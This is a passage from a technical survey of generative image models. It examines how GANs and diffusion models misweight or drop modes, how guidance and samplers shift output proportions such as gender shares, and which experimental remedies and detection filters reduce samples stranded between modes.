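In *When to Lock Attention*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the changing-prediction signal of Aithal and colleagues to decide when a video editor should hold the background fixed. They assume, without testing it, that the faults this prevents are interpolated samples.

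### What GANs leave out

Researchers first audited mode weights in GANs. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox, which is that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday even though there are 366 possible dates. Likewise, if a generator can produce only N equally likely images, a batch of about √N images will probably contain a duplicate. They generated batches of faces, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and judged by eye whether any pair showed the same face.

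Batches of about 400 faces from a DCGAN trained on CelebA contained a duplicate at least half of the time, which suggests that the model can generate fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set has more than 200,000 images. For ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder, duplicates were this frequent only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces differed from their nearest training images, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

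Checking a batch of samples for duplicates measures how concentrated a model's output is more than how many different images it can produce. A model that gave 10% of its samples to a single face would probably produce a duplicate in a batch of 20, however varied the rest were. On small photographs in ten classes, a stronger GAN produced duplicates in batches of 50 for cars and frogs but only in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and ships, so variety differed greatly between classes.

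Arora and Zhang also found a spurious mode in a DCGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms. The same corrupted noise pattern appeared in 43 of 900 generated images, about 5%. The test did not work on VAEs, because the faces they generated were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined which objects GANs leave out. It used a segmentation network to assign every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the area each class covered. Progressive GAN, trained on photographs of churches, generated too few people, cars and fences. The paper summarised the differences as a distance, using the FID formula with object areas in place of classifier features. For bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN, which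 still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

A segmentation network might miss a badly drawn person, making a distortion look like an omission. To check for this, Bau and colleagues searched for the closest reconstructions of real photographs that the generator's later layers could produce. Large human figures were absent from these reconstructions, and the church or bedroom background filled their place.

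### Depth and the share of men

Diffusion models rarely lose whole categories, but they may overproduce common categories at the expense of rare ones. To test the effect of network depth, Hakemi and colleagues trained diffusion models with different numbers of encoding blocks, the stages in which the network compresses the image. They trained the models without labels or prompts on CelebA, where 41.68% of the faces are men, and generated 10,000 images from each.

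| Encoding blocks | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Training data | 41.7% |
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 2, enlarged | 40.9% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

Chance alone would move each figure by about half a percentage point. The enlarged model has about as many parameters as the six-block one but shows almost no bias, so parameter count cannot be the cause of the bias. The same trend appeared in models trained on handwritten 6s and 9s mixed in proportions from 60:40 to 90:10. LPIPS, a standard measure of visual variety, rose by about a quarter from the shallowest face model to the deepest, so ranking the models by variety would have favoured the deepest, which was also the most biased.

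Hakemi and colleagues explain the trend by comparing a diffusion model to a nearest-neighbour method. They argue that a deeper encoder produces more abstract codes, which makes the model average over more training examples at once, and that a large neighbourhood tends to favour the majority. This explanation fits the data, but it omits the sampler and the noise levels at which a sample's mode is determined. They also report only one value for each depth, so it is unclear how much two training runs at the same depth would differ.

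### Guidance changes the weights by itself

Text-to-image systems add another influence. Most of them use classifier-free guidance, which combines two scores from the same network, one given the prompt y and one without it:

s̃(x) = s(x|y) + w · (s(x|y) − s(x))

The guidance strength w is zero for ordinary sampling. A larger w makes images match the prompt better and reduces their variety.

By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p(y|x), so guidance favours images that are easy to recognise as matching the prompt. This shifts the weights. Suppose that a mode has weight π among images that match the prompt and weight u among all images, and that its shape is the same in both. The guided density then gives it a weight proportional to

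π · (π/u)^w

The table applies this formula to a prompt for which 70% of the matching training images show men.

| Guidance strength w | Men, if 50% of all images show men | Men, if 80% of all images show men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 32% |
| 6.5 | 99.8% | 7% |

The last row corresponds to a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that match the prompt from the average image. It favors the majority in the first column and works against it in the second, even though the learned scores are exact.

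A sampler's output does not match the formula exactly, because the guided densities at successive noise levels are not noisy versions of one another. For the first column, however, solving the deterministic process numerically with two well-separated modes on a line and w = 1 gives 85% men, almost the same as the formula gives.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) measured how guidance affects bias in generated images of digits on coloured backgrounds. In the training datasets, each digit appears on its own colour in most images, for example 90%, and on a different colour in the rest. The bias is the share of generated images in which the digit appears on its own colour. It rose with guidance strength, from below the share in the training data at low strength with few sampling steps to above it at high strength.

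One of these experiments used a plain average of the scores for each digit as the unconditional score. This is correct only where the noise hides which digit the image contains. At lower noise, the average should give more weight to the visible digit, so the experiment may overstate the effect of standard guidance.

Guidance makes audits of text-to-image systems hard to interpret. If a system draws 97% of its lawyers as men, the cause may be the training images, the model's failure to learn them well or the guidance setting. Some audits compare the output with the real proportion of male lawyers, but this cannot separate the causes. Roos and colleagues describe a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from the difference between detailed training captions and short, gender-neutral test prompts. Some amplification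 remained after they allowed for this.

### Steps and fresh noise

Roos and colleagues also changed the sampler without changing the trained network. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used a deterministic sampler. A second model, which can answer questions about images, labelled each person as male or not. As the number of sampling steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by a factor of about four.

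The analysis included 5,990 usable images at 6 steps and 673 at 250 steps, so chance can't explain a difference this large in the share of men. However, it included only images with one clearly visible face, and this filter may have removed different kinds of images at different step counts. As the number of steps increased, image quality, measured by a model of human preferences, stopped improving long before the share of men stopped rising.

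On the coloured digits, taking more steps raised the share of matching colours only if the sampler added fresh noise, and adding more noise also raised it. Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths lead to common images, so a random jump to another path will usually land on one of these. With exact scores, jumps towards and away from common images would balance, so a net drift towards common images requires errors in the learned score or in the steps.

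Fresh noise changed the bias only if they added it while the noise in the image had a standard deviation between about 5 and 40. The speciation formula of Biroli and colleagues predicts roughly this. The background colour shifts about 900 pixels together, and with pixel values between −1 and 1, the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance is also about 900. A sample's colour should then become fixed when the noise has a standard deviation of about 30.

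It is less certain whether models trained on photographs of faces amplify or reduce the imbalance in their data. Roos and colleagues used a dataset in which most young people are women and most older people are men. They report that 95% of its images fit this pattern, but a graph of their results gives 99.5%. If 98% of a model's images fit the pattern, the model would have amplified the imbalance relative to the first figure but reduced it relative to the second.

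### Samples that crowd together

A deterministic sampler can also distort the weights on a finer scale. In *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CelebA. For each generated image, they counted how many others lay within a fixed pixel distance. They compared the extremes of these counts with those of the training set, because a crowded region shows up as a few images with very many neighbours.

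Deterministic samplers produced crowds of similar images, especially with wider networks and longer training, while stochastic samplers run on the same networks did not. Each image in these crowds looked good, but its nearest neighbours tended to share its background colour, the direction of the face and the gender of the person. Background colour strongly affects pixel distance, so images with similar backgrounds would be neighbours in any dataset, but comparison with training images and stochastic samples shows that the crowding was excessive.

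This can happen inside a single mode, so it is not mode imbalance in the usual sense, but the cause that Zhang and colleagues propose also matters for mode weights. They found that training on low noise levels makes the network worse at high ones. On CIFAR-10, wider networks fitted the low-noise scores better and the high-noise scores worse. Deterministic sampling carries the resulting error from step to step, while the fresh noise added in stochastic sampling scrambles it.

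The high-noise steps also determine which mode a sample ends up in, so the same errors could shift the mode weights. They might account for the bias of deep models, although the enlarged shallow model of Hakemi and colleagues stayed close to the data, which suggests that width alone is not enough to cause the bias. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the shares of any attribute, so the link between these errors and mode imbalance is still a guess.

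The effect of adding fresh noise during sampling also differs between studies. The added noise reduces miscounted fingers and crowding, but it raised the majority's share on the coloured digits. A sampler chosen for cleaner images may therefore reproduce the proportions of the modes less accurately.

### When the weights are the answer

For most users of an image generator, a weight that is wrong by ten points is a matter of fairness or taste. Dennehy and colleagues point out that scientists and doctors also use generative models, and that wrong mode weights can spoil their estimates of uncertainty. In some problems the weights are the result itself. A molecule that switches between two shapes, A and B, spends a fixed share of its time in each, and these shares give the difference in free energy between them:

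F_B − F_A = kT · log(w_A/w_B)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, and kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature.

Free energy depends on the logarithm of a state's probability, so errors in the weights of common states have little effect on it. An error of 12 percentage points in a weight of 0.4, as in the digit experiment of Dennehy and colleagues, would change a molecule's free energy difference by only about 0.3 kcal/mol, which is within the 1 kcal/mol accuracy chemists usually aim for. Errors in rare states matter more. A model that gives 0.1% of its samples to a shape that should have 1% is off by 1.4 kcal/mol, although its total variation error is below one percentage point.

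For molecules, unlike photographs, physics provides a formula for the energy of each configuration, which gives the true density up to a constant. Researchers can therefore compare the weight a model gives each mode with the weight from a long simulation.

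## Experiments that change the suspected cause

Most of the comparisons so far involve models that differ in several ways at once. The VAE of Salmona and colleagues had a gentler slope than their GAN and interpolated more, but it also had a different training objective, and either difference could explain the result. If an experiment changes only the slope and the failure appears or disappears as a result, the slope is one of its causes.

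Most of these experiments are attempted remedies, in which researchers who want fewer stray samples between modes change whatever they think produces them. A remedy's success is weaker evidence for the suspected cause if the remedy works in some other way, as a filter does when it discards bad samples without changing what produces them. Most of these studies also count stray samples without reporting mode weights, so a method can appear successful when it has only moved those samples to the wrong mode.

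### The slope of a generator

Salmona and colleagues retrained their GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits the generator's slope to 1. All of its samples then fell in one mode, consistent with the argument from the slope bound. A slope of 1 is just enough to reproduce one Gaussian mode of ν exactly, with the map g(z) = z + m.

They then replaced the hard limit with a penalty that pulls the generator's steepest slope towards a chosen target, and trained GANs with slopes of about 5, 15 and 25. As the slope rose, the GAN began to produce both modes but became more prone to mode collapse. The slope bound implies that an evenly split generator at m = 10 must leave at least 68%, 26% and 16% of its samples in the gap at these slopes, respectively.

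The experiment shows that limiting the slope is enough to make a GAN drop a mode, because the data and the basic GAN stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about why the steeper GANs were unstable, since the penalty also changes the loss that the generator minimises. The constraint, which engineers add for stability, turned a 50:50 mixture into 100:0, the largest possible error in the weights.

### Breaking up the latent space

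The slope bound assumes a single Gaussian latent. If the latent distribution has a gap, the generator can put its ramp there, where few draws land. Suppose z comes from a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred at −3 and +3. With a slope of 10, a generator of ν at m = 10 needs to leave only 0.6% of its samples in the gap, compared with 38% for the single Gaussian latent. With the latent centres at −10 and +10, the latent distribution equals ν, so the identity map is a perfect generator.

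DeliGAN (Gurumurthy et al., 2017) uses this idea and learns the components of the latent mixture by gradient descent. DMLGAN (Khayatkhoei et al., 2018) instead trains several generators and rewards them for producing recognisably different samples, so that each can specialise in its own part of the data. Because the generators are separate functions, the model can switch from one to another without a continuous transition between their outputs.

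Tanielian and colleagues retrained both designs alongside an ordinary Wasserstein GAN on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes. The table also includes their truncation method, which keeps only the 80% of samples at which the generator is least steep. They computed FID with a separate classifier for each dataset, so the scores cannot be compared across datasets.

| Method | Digits: precision | Recall | FID | Clothes: precision | Recall | FID |
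|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 91.2% | 93.7% | 24.3 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 259.7 |
| Mixture latent (DeliGAN) | 89.0% | 93.6% | 31.7 | 88.5% | 85.3% | 310.9 |
| Several generators (DMLGAN) | 93.4% | 92.3% | 16.8 | 87.4% | 88.1% | 253.0 |
| Truncation, keeping 80% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 33.1 | 89.8% | 84.9% | 396.2 |

Using several generators raised precision on both datasets with little or no loss of recall, which supports the view that a connected latent space causes some of the bad samples. The mixture latent gave inconsistent results and lowered precision on the digits, so a latent distribution with gaps is not enough if training fails to align them with the gaps in the data.

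Both designs add cost. Users have to find the right number of components or generators by trial, and training several generators takes more computation.

With multiple generators, the probability of choosing each one also limits the mode weights that the model can fit without placing samples between modes. Take data with weights of 80% and 20% and two generators that the model picks equally often. One generator can serve the larger mode alone, but the other must then split its samples 60:40 between the modes, so it still needs a ramp. If each generator serves a different mode, no samples fall between the modes, but the weights are 50:50, an error that precision and recall would not detect.

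### Discarding samples from steep regions

Truncation leaves the trained generator unchanged. For each latent draw z, Tanielian and colleagues estimate the size of the generator's Jacobian by perturbing z slightly at random and measuring how far the output moves. They then reject the samples with the largest estimates. Ten perturbations per sample gave consistent results, so each candidate needs eleven passes through the network instead of one.

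The claim that truncation beats both rival designs in precision holds for the clothes, but on the digits truncation only ties with DMLGAN. The rejected images fit the theory. The steepest samples were digits that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and shoes with impossible shapes.

They also applied the method to BigGAN, a large GAN that generates photographs of a requested ImageNet class. When 128 generated images of a class were sorted by steepness, the spurious ones were concentrated in the last row. On varied classes such as bubbles and house finches, rejection by steepness gave better precision and recall than BigGAN's own truncation trick, which draws z from a narrower Gaussian. The truncation trick did well on simpler classes such as parachutes. A single class of photographs can therefore contain gaps, although the bubble class was a favourable choice for showing them.

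The experiment locates the bad samples but doesn't change the generator that produces them. It is therefore weaker evidence about causes than the experiment on slope-limited GANs, although the two results agree.

Rejecting samples also shifts the mode weights. If a generator sends 80% of its latent draws to one mode and 20% to the other, and truncation removes the fifth of all draws closest to the border between them, the smaller mode's share of the remaining samples falls to about 14%, because the border strip takes up a larger part of the smaller cell. The method also removes more samples from modes with more internal variety, because the generator has to be steep there to produce that variety. Truncation raised FID by 36% on the digits and 53% on the clothes. Lost variety or shifted weights would raise FID, though Tanielian and colleagues attribute the increase to FID being unsuitable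 for separated modes.

### Steepening the score while sampling

For diffusion models, the main suspect is a learned score that is too smooth between modes. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, leave the trained network alone and correct its output at each late sampling step. They subtract a multiple α of the output's second derivative, which they estimate by running the network at nearby points a distance δ away. In one dimension they use α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the corrected output is

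3f(x) − f(x + 0.1) − f(x − 0.1)

where f is the network's noise prediction. On any straight stretch this returns f(x) unchanged. Where the curve bends over a peak, it raises the peak.

They tested the correction on a one-dimensional mixture and a two-dimensional grid, applying it only in the last 50 of 1,000 steps. The number of samples between modes fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. This is strong evidence that the shape of the score causes these stray samples, because the network, the noise schedule and the number of steps stayed the same. The learned curves probably bend inside the gap, because the correction would do nothing in the middle of Chen's straight line.

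The correction is unlikely to change the weights of such a mixture, because it starts after the modes have separated and mainly affects samples still near a midpoint between them. The total difference between the generated and true histograms stayed the same or fell slightly, whereas a large shift in weights would have increased it. The extra network passes add about 10% to the computation in one dimension and 20% in two.

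The results were less encouraging on the Simple Shapes images. Among 1,000 images, the correction reduced the share with a doubled shape from 6.0% to 2.1% but raised the share of blank, noisy images from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.0%. The correction pushed samples away from the doubled shapes without bringing them to valid images. It also more than doubled the number of network passes.

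Chandran and colleagues also had to apply it earlier, between 400 and 200 steps from the end, because it had no effect in the last steps. Under their cosine noise schedule, 65% to 90% of the variance at that stage comes from the image. The instability that Aithal and colleagues found in the same kind of image appeared when less than 1% of the variance came from the image. The two studies therefore disagree about when a doubled shape arises, and the smoothness of the score in the last few steps cannot explain the doubling in either case.

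### Guidance towards the nearest mode

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos et al., 2025) steepens the score with a classifier that works on noisy images. At each step the classifier finds the most probable class c for the current sample, and the sampler adds λ times the gradient of log p(c|x) to the score. Ordinary classifier guidance fixes the class at the start, but here it can change during sampling. For ν with exact scores and λ = 1, the sum is the score of the more probable mode alone, so it jumps from one mode's score to the other's instead of changing smoothly.

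They also checked that guidance changed the score in the intended place. In one of their datasets, every training image contains shapes of a single kind. They took a faulty image with two kinds and followed the score along a direction that changes only the left-hand shape. The ordinary model's score was close to zero around the fault, so it did not push the sample out, but the score with guidance was large. Guidance made no difference along a direction that only moves a shape sideways.

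With 25 deterministic sampling steps, dynamic guidance removed 74% of the faulty images on this dataset, 73% on the shapes of Aithal and colleagues, and 45% on hands. Guidance towards a fixed class removed 11% on this dataset and 18% on hands, and slightly increased the faults on the shapes.

The method can distort the mode weights. At high noise, a sample carries almost no information about its class, so the most probable class is the most common one, and the method pushes every sample towards it. We can calculate the effect for a version of ν with weights of 80% and 20%, exact scores, a perfect classifier, λ = 1 and the deterministic sampler. If guidance acts from the first step, the lighter mode receives 4.8% of the samples instead of 20%. If guidance starts only after the modes have separated, the weights barely change.

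Results on ImageNet show a similar dependence on timing, though for coverage and not for weights.

| Steps with guidance (counting down from 1,000) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 to 0 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 800 to 400 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 600 to 200 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Guidance throughout sampling reduced recall by almost half, while starting it late did not reduce recall. Triaridis and colleagues chose the window from 800 to 400, which has the highest precision. They acknowledge that some classes then appear too often, and they attribute this to the initial noise and to the classifier's bias toward classes that are easy to identify.

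In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) also found this fault on a grid of 25 Gaussians, where the true distribution is known. Dynamic guidance nearly halved the share of stray samples between the modes, but the generated distribution as a whole moved further from the true one, with the maximum mean discrepancy between the two rising from 0.010 to 0.080. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's bias, which made sampling of the modes uneven.

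For text-to-image models, Triaridis and colleagues replace the classifier with a model that matches the half-finished image to the closest of several more specific prompts, such as a horse galloping or a horse lying down. Eighteen people judged images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the share they considered faulty fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. The choice of specific prompts now influences how often each pose appears, but the study did not measure this effect.

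### A steeper score from training

Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. They had already shown that stronger weight decay makes the score smoother and stray samples more common, and their method tries to make the score sharper and stray samples rarer. They add a penalty that shrinks as the score's Jacobian grows. Finding the full Jacobian takes too much computation, so they use a variance that the network also learns, the variance σ² of the noise that the sampler adds at each step. They take −1/σ² as the slope of the score in each coordinate.

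| Dataset | Faulty images, pixel model | With the penalty | Faulty images, model on compressed codes | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Digits | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Simple Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |

The cards and chessboards are new datasets with simple rules, so a program can check every image. The fault rate fell in every comparison, but the size of the effect on hands is uncertain because the plain model's rate was 23.3% in one comparison and 11.0% in another.

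It is less clear that a steeper score produced the improvement. Because the penalty uses −1/σ² as its slope, the model can satisfy it directly by predicting a smaller variance, which reduces the noise that the sampler adds. The score itself changes only through the layers that the two predictions share. The mixtures, where the true score is known, give some support to the intended explanation. In one dimension the score's error fell by 26% and the rate of strays by 48%, while on the two-dimensional grid they fell by only 5% and 9%. The samples improved more where the score improved more, but two cases cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the variance. Training with the penalty while sampling with a fixed variance would separate them.

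The penalty also needs careful tuning. On the digits, Bhosale and colleagues tried three ways of spreading it over the noise levels, which gave fault rates of 3.5%, 5.0% and 7.8%, compared with 4.5% for the plain model.

Bhosale and colleagues do not report mode weights. The pixel model's recall on ImageNet rose from 0.18 to 0.43, so the penalty did not narrow its coverage. However, recall measures only whether the model reaches a region. The penalty is heaviest at low noise, after samples have settled into modes, which should limit any direct effect on the weights.

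### Fresh noise in the last steps

The smoothness of the score cannot explain why DDIM interpolates more than DDPM with the same network. Ashiq and colleagues tested the other suspected cause, DDIM's lack of added noise, by putting some noise back. They started samples at points on the segments between modes, with nine of DDIM's 50 steps left. DDIM's samples stayed between the modes if they started within 0.15 times the mode spacing of the midpoint. Adding a few DDPM steps to the deterministic run left fewer samples between modes, and the reduction was larger for samples that had started near a midpoint.

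This intervention is well controlled because both arms use the same network and starting points and differ only in a handful of noisy steps. It also takes little compute, since each extra step is one pass through the network. It doesn't explain why samples come near a midpoint in the first place, and DDIM brought more of them there in earlier counts.

Adding noise this late should not change the mode weights. With nine steps left, the midpoint between modes was at least 3.7 standard deviations of a noisy mode from either centre, so only about one settled sample in ten thousand could be on the wrong side of it. Roos and colleagues found that fresh noise changed the balance of their coloured digits only at much higher noise levels. A sampler that runs without noise while modes are forming and adds it at the end may therefore leave fewer samples between modes without changing the weights. Counting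 the samples in each mode with and without the added steps would test this.

### One pass instead of many

If a diffusion model needs many passes to build a steep map out of gentle ones, removing the extra passes should bring the old failure back. Distillation removes them by training a one-step generator, the student, to imitate a diffusion model, the teacher. The student is a push-forward model, so the slope bound limits it, however steep the teacher's chain is.

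How the student is trained probably determines whether it interpolates between modes or drops them. One option is to minimise the squared distance between the student's output for each noise vector and the sample that the teacher's deterministic process produces from the same vector. For ν at m = 10, a student with a slope of 400 that covers both modes has a mean squared error of about 0.7, compared with about 200 for one that sends everything to the right-hand mode. This objective strongly favours interpolation over dropping a mode. It also keeps the ramp close to where the teacher divides its samples, so the student should inherit the teacher's mode weights, including any errors in them. A student that learns from a discriminator, without paired targets, lacks this constraint and could drop modes as a GAN does.

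These are predictions from the theory. Salmona and colleagues compared VAEs, GANs and multi-step diffusion models, and Ashiq and colleagues varied the number of deterministic steps, but neither group distilled its diffusion model into a single step. A simple test would be to distill one teacher into students of several sizes on the running example. The share of samples each student leaves in the gap should follow the slope bound. In an 80:20 version, the share of samples in the lighter mode would show whether the students preserve the mode weights.

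### Detecting stray samples

Detection leaves the model unchanged and tries to recognise its bad samples. The variance filter of Aithal and colleagues flags samples whose estimated final output keeps changing. It worked better on their one-dimensional mixture than on images of hands, and on the 25-mode grid it removed 96% of the bad samples and kept 95% of the good ones. A user can store the estimates during sampling, which needs no extra network passes, or compute them afterwards by adding noise to a finished sample at several levels and running the network once at each.

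Triaridis and colleagues tested this filter against their own method and found it much weaker. Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed 18% of the faulty images on the shapes of Aithal and colleagues and 9% on hands. Their formula compares the numbers of faulty images before and after discarding, so discarding 10% at random would also remove about 10%, and the filter did no better than chance on hands. They used 25 sampling steps, which leaves fewer estimates to compare than a run of 1,000. Their models may also have produced more faulty images than a 10% cut could remove.

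Sobieski and colleagues found the same variance filter effective on hands with 40 sampling steps, and compared it with two others. One of them perturbs the initial noise slightly, reruns the whole sampler 32 times and measures how far the results spread. For small perturbations, this spread measures the size of the Jacobian of the whole chain, so the filter is the diffusion counterpart of Tanielian and colleagues' truncation. It did slightly better than the variance filter. Faulty images from a diffusion model therefore tend to come from the places where its whole map from noise to image is steepest, as they do in a GAN. But the test takes more than 30 times as much computation as generating the image.

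The best of the three filters estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an image can change and remain plausible to the model. It uses the training loss for this, adding a little noise to the finished image, having the network predict that noise, and summing the squared error. The network can predict noise that pushes the image off the data's surface but can't distinguish noise along the surface from ordinary variation, so each direction along the surface adds about 1 to the total.

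Sobieski and colleagues conclude that a faulty hand has spurious extra dimensions, such as a variable number of fingers. For samples between modes, a high estimate has a simpler explanation. With the exact score and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the estimated dimension is about 2.6 at the midpoint of ν at m = 10, and about 1 inside a mode. Data on a line cannot have 2.6 dimensions. The estimate is too high because the network treats the sample's position as the result of noise and predicts a strong push towards a mode. The filter can therefore detect interpolation even when there is no extra dimension.

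#### Lowering the estimated dimension

Sobieski and colleagues used the estimated dimension to correct sampling, in a method called intrinsic quenching. In a short window at low noise, the sampler also moves down the gradient of the estimated dimension, but only for samples whose estimate is unusually high. People judged the resulting images without knowing which method had produced each one. On the grid, a sample instead counted as faulty if it lay more than three standard deviations from every mode.

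| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | Dynamic guidance | Intrinsic quenching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 29.7% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Digits | 37.3% | 23.6% | 10.2% |
| Simple Shapes | 25.8% | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| 25 Gaussians | 20.2% | 11.1% | 8.9% |

The correction worked on every dataset in the table. Dynamic guidance did not match the gains its inventors reported on hands or shapes, perhaps because the models, samplers and classifiers differed. On 64 images of hands from Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, quenching lowered the fault rate from 77% to 53%. But no single setting worked for all the images, so Sobieski and colleagues had to tune the correction case by case.

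The drop in faulty samples came with some loss of spread. On the grid, the distance from the true distribution rose from 0.010 to 0.016, and without the rule that spares normal samples, quenching squeezed the samples too tightly into the modes. On hands, two measures of variety fell slightly. Sobieski and colleagues attribute this to the removal of faulty hands, which had inflated both measures, and report that the correct hands were as varied as before.

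Their theorem shows that, at low noise, the corrected score belongs to the model's own density multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with dimension. If samples could still move between modes, a mode whose images can vary in many ways would therefore lose weight to a simpler one. The correction acts only in a short window at the end of sampling, which prevents most such moves, so it should preserve the weights as the other late corrections do.

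### Training on generated data

Recursive training, in which each model learns from the previous model's output, is a harder test for filters because it makes a small fault rate grow. Aithal and colleagues found that a 25-mode grid had almost merged into one mode after 20 generations, and that the share of doubled shapes on Simple Shapes grew at an increasing rate. They repeated both experiments with a variance filter. Each model generated more samples than the next one needed, and the filter selected which to discard. In a control, they discarded the same number at random.

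The filtered runs contained fewer faulty samples than the control in every generation, on both the grid and the shapes. On MNIST digits, where each model generated 65,000 images and passed on 60,000, the filter slowed the rise in FID. The comparison with the control is convincing evidence that faulty samples in the training set, and not just repeated training, drive much of the collapse.

Bhosale and colleagues used generated data to improve a model, rather than just slow its decline. They trained on 90,000 images of playing cards, generated 15,000 more, and used an exact rule checker to discard the invalid ones. They added the rest to the training set and trained again from scratch. Over six rounds the fault rate fell from 7.98% to 1.07%. More data alone would probably have helped, though perhaps not this much, since even a fault rate inversely proportional to the size of the training set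 would have fallen only to about 4.4%. However, they did not run a control that added unfiltered images. The method also relies on rules that a program can check exactly, which few kinds of data have.

Filtering between generations can slowly distort the mode weights even when it works well. Suppose that a mode holds 10% of the data and that the filter keeps good samples from it 95% as often as good samples from other modes. The mode's share falls to 9.5% after one generation and 3.8% after 20, even if every model learns its training set perfectly. A lower rate for a rare mode is plausible because a network learns that mode from fewer examples, so its estimates there may vary more.

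The MNIST experiment could hardly reveal this kind of drift, because its models generated each digit on request, which fixed the digits' shares before the filter acted. Aithal and colleagues also plotted precision and recall, which showed little loss of diversity, but neither measure changes when a mode shrinks without disappearing. Counting the samples in each mode before and after every round of filtering would show the drift directly.
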